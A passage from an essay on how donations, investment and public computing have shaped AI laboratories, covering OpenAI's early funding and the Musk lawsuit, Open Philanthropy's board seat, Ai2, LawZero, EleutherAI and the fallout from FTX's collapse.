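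Contributions over the four years came to about $130 million, or 13% of the sum announced. This doesn't prove that the donors broke their word, because OpenAI had never planned to spend the whole amount quickly. But it couldn't pay for chips with pledges. (Expenses fell in 2019 because most of the staff moved to the new for-profit company.)

In its 2016 application for charitable status, OpenAI also told the tax authorities that it didn't plan to develop commercial products or enter joint ventures with companies, and that it would make its research freely available, as ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports. A charity may change its plans if it reports the changes, so these statements didn't bind OpenAI as a contract would.

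### Open Philanthropy's board seat

The clearest attempt to buy influence over safety with a donation came in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy was funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee the company's safety and governance work with another director.

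Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected most of the benefit of its grant to OpenAI to come from their partnership rather than from the money. It didn't restrict the grant to particular projects. But it planned to decide after three years whether to renew the grant, based partly on whether OpenAI was reducing the risks from advanced AI, which gave OpenAI a financial reason to take those risks seriously.

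Open Philanthropy supplied about 30% of contributions to the OpenAI charity in 2017 and 20% in 2018, if each instalment arrived in the year it was meant for. Its $30 million got it a vote on OpenAI's board, which Microsoft didn't get for about $13 billion. A charity that needs $10 million has reason to give its donor a seat, whereas a company that several large investors want to fund can refuse one.

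Open Philanthropy lost most of its financial leverage over OpenAI before it could threaten not to renew its grant. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, a hundred times the annual grant. Karnofsky kept his vote on the board until 2021, after Open Philanthropy had stopped being an important funder.

The grant also shows how personal relationships can complicate a donor's oversight. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky lived with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties probably helped him learn what was happening at OpenAI, but they could also have made it awkward for him to end the funding.

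### Why OpenAI turned to investors

In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that OpenAI should expand from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible. Buying the chips would cost $12 million, and running them would cost another $5 million to $6 million in the first year. Together, these costs were more than half of what donors gave in 2017. He thought the hardware needed for AGI would eventually cost less than $10 billion. Collecting $10 billion would have taken 200 years at the 2018 rate of giving.

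The email is one of many that OpenAI (2024) published while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI chose which emails to include and had a strong incentive to leave out any that hurt its case, but the messages are dated and quote people on both sides.

Musk, Brockman and Sutskever were discussing a for-profit company by 13 July 2017, but the negotiations broke down over control. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and the post of chief executive, and on 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote that this could give him "unilateral absolute control" over AGI. Nine minutes later, Musk told them either to leave or to continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying.

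Musk's pressure on OpenAI was about as direct as a donor's pressure gets, but it had less effect than one might expect. Hoffman paid for salaries and operations in the meantime. In February 2018 OpenAI (2018) announced a larger contribution from Hoffman and several new donors, including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It said that Musk was leaving the board to avoid a conflict with his work at Tesla and would continue to donate, but it did not mention the dispute. Contributions rose by half that year. Musk was largely free to decide how to use his own money, but other donors could replace it.

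OpenAI's leaders had the idea of becoming a company two months before Musk stopped donating, so losing him can't have prompted it. His departure may have made the change more urgent.

It is less clear whether the founders had any real alternative. In January 2018, Brockman wrote that people who believed AGI was near had an "appetite for donations" but a "very large appetite for investments". The published emails contain no sign that OpenAI asked donors for billions and failed to get them. The founders considered other routes, including a merger with Tesla, a sale of digital tokens to the public, and a government project at some later date.

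The charity's immediate finances are also unclear. Altman told Musk in December 2018 that OpenAI had enough money for about two more years, "even with aggressive growth". The tax filing for that year shows total assets of $25.9 million, which would have covered six months at the rate it was then spending. Altman may have been counting gifts that donors hadn't yet paid, or investments he expected to raise. Musk replied nine days later that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

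When OpenAI announced its for-profit company in March 2019, it wrote that it had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned" (OpenAI, 2019). The evidence best supports calling this a decision. OpenAI could not afford to compete with Google at the frontier while remaining a donor-funded charity, but its leaders chose which of the two to give up. With $50 million a year, they could have run a respectable laboratory for safety research and smaller models. They thought such a laboratory would have little influence on how AGI turned out, so competition probably mattered as much as cost.

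Personal gain may also have played a part. Brockman wrote that OpenAI was losing recruits almost entirely over pay, and a charity can't offer shares. In the September email to Musk and Altman, he and Sutskever admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions while they were working for a nonprofit. Yet four months later Brockman wrote that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit.

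### Musk v. OpenAI

A donor who dislikes what a charity does with a gift can usually do little except stop giving, because American law mostly leaves enforcement to state attorneys general. A donor has a better chance in court if the gift created a charitable trust, which requires the recipient to use the money for an agreed purpose. Musk tried to prove that his gifts to OpenAI had created such a trust.

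Elon Musk gave OpenAI less than $45 million by OpenAI's count, including $38 million through an intermediary. He sued in 2024, and in March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers considered whether to block OpenAI's restructuring before a trial. She indicated that she would probably block it if the donations had created a trust, but it wasn't clear that they had, according to Fortune (2025).

In January 2026 the judge refused to dismiss Musk's claims for breach of charitable trust, fraud and unjust enrichment, according to the order published by FindLaw. Musk claimed he had given on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. The judge found the evidence unclear and left the question for trial, and she ruled that Musk could still sue even though he had given through an intermediary, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial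 With Musk*.

The emails make both terms look doubtful. Sutskever had told Musk that it was "totally OK to not share the science" once OpenAI got closer to building AI, and Musk answered "Yup". Musk had also discussed a for-profit structure and had a company registered for the purpose. But in September 2017 he had told the founders to continue as a nonprofit or leave, and the charity's application for tax exemption had promised open research. A few sentences in a written grant agreement would have settled much of this.

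Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, Mekelburg and Burnson reported in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (2026). He still sought $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Avoided a Costly Court Loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

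The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the case. The time limit for suing was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, as The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* explains. Musk testified that he did not understand the extent of OpenAI's transformation until 2023. But OpenAI had sent him an advance copy of its announcement in 2019, and he had asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest in the new company.

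Musk said he would appeal. The appeal that International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) described as under way in July was in a separate trade secrets case brought by his company xAI.

The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, so the case didn't establish whether a donor can hold an AI developer to its founding purpose. It does show how easily a donor can miss the deadline. A laboratory can change in small steps over several years, and a donor who waits to see where they lead may lose the right to sue. Musk was also an awkward plaintiff for a test case because he owned a competitor that would have gained from a ruling against OpenAI.

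The lawsuit may have had some effect anyway. In May 2025, two months after the judge's warning, OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control. But the attorneys general were also pressing OpenAI on this point, and they obtained binding conditions without going to trial.

### Ai2, LawZero and EleutherAI

Ai2, which Paul Allen founded in Seattle in 2014, publishes its OLMo language models along with the data and code used to train them. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised Ai2 $152 million over five years to build open models for scientists. About half of this was equipment and support from Nvidia rather than cash. Ai2 would find it hard to keep those models secret for safety reasons, because its funders are paying for open models.

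Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, launched LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors including Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences. LawZero is trying to build an AI that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals of its own, and could serve as a check on companies' agents. It can spend years on this without a product, but testing the idea at the size of the largest commercial models would be much harder.

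Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $9.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107 million a day. LawZero's starting budget would have covered less than seven hours of that spending. The five-year award to Ai2 would have covered about a day and a half, and all the donations OpenAI received from 2016 to 2019 would have covered a little over a day. Research that depends more on good ideas than on large training runs can still be worth doing on these budgets.

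Reliance on donated computing limited the size of the models EleutherAI could train. Volunteers started it in 2020 to make an open equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. They couldn't afford to rent enough chips, so they used capacity donated by Google and then by the cloud company CoreWeave. The largest language model they trained this way, in 2022, had 20 billion parameters.

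In 2023 EleutherAI became a nonprofit institute, with support from donors including the AI companies Stability AI and Hugging Face, and focused more on studying how models work and how to evaluate them. This change of strategy followed a change of donors, but the donors may not have caused it. EleutherAI said that other groups were now releasing large open models, which made its original project less necessary.

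### When a large donor fails

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 showed how quickly funding from a small group of donors can disappear. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and his colleagues had paid for the Future Fund, which had committed about $160 million by that September, some of it to AI safety. The fund's staff resigned within days of the crisis and warned that it would probably fail to honour many of its promises.

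Some recipients also risked losing money they had already received. When a company goes bankrupt, its administrators can try to recover gifts it made while it couldn't pay its debts, because it got nothing of value in return. FTX's administrators investigated $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, had received. Effective Ventures, which housed several charities, agreed to return about $27 million. The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems safe, decided on its own to return $1.25 million because it thought the money belonged to FTX's customers and creditors.

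A charity that has spent a grant on salaries can't easily return it. If someone tries to reclaim the grant, the charity may have to stop hiring until the claim is settled, even if it eventually keeps the money.

FTX's collapse did much less damage to Anthropic, in which FTX had invested $500 million in 2022. FTX held shares in Anthropic, so its administrators could recover money by selling them to other investors, which they did in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. Anthropic kept the original cash, so in this respect equity is a safer source of money than a gift.

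Open Philanthropy invited applications from groups that had lost FTX grants, which reduced the harm. It also became more selective because far more good projects were competing for its money. The field had fewer large donors, so those that remained gained influence they had not sought.

### Publicly funded computing

Governments can give a laboratory computing time without asking for shares or a product, and they have paid for some sizeable models. In 2022 an international group of volunteers trained BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on the French state's Jean Zay supercomputer. BLOOM appeared two years after GPT-3 but matched it in size, which EleutherAI had been unable to do with donated chips. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, trained on the public Alps supercomputer.

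Public supercomputers are still small by commercial standards. Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. That sum would cover about three days of Anthropic's computing. Public programmes also divide their capacity among many users. The National AI Research Resource pilot, which the American government started in 2024, has supported hundreds of projects, so none gets enough computing power to train a frontier model.

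If a government reserved a whole machine for one laboratory, the laboratory couldn't replace it as a supplier, and renewal would depend on budgets and elections. For safety work on existing open models, a modest allocation may be enough, and a laboratory could combine it with gifts from several donors so that losing any one donor wouldn't stop the research.
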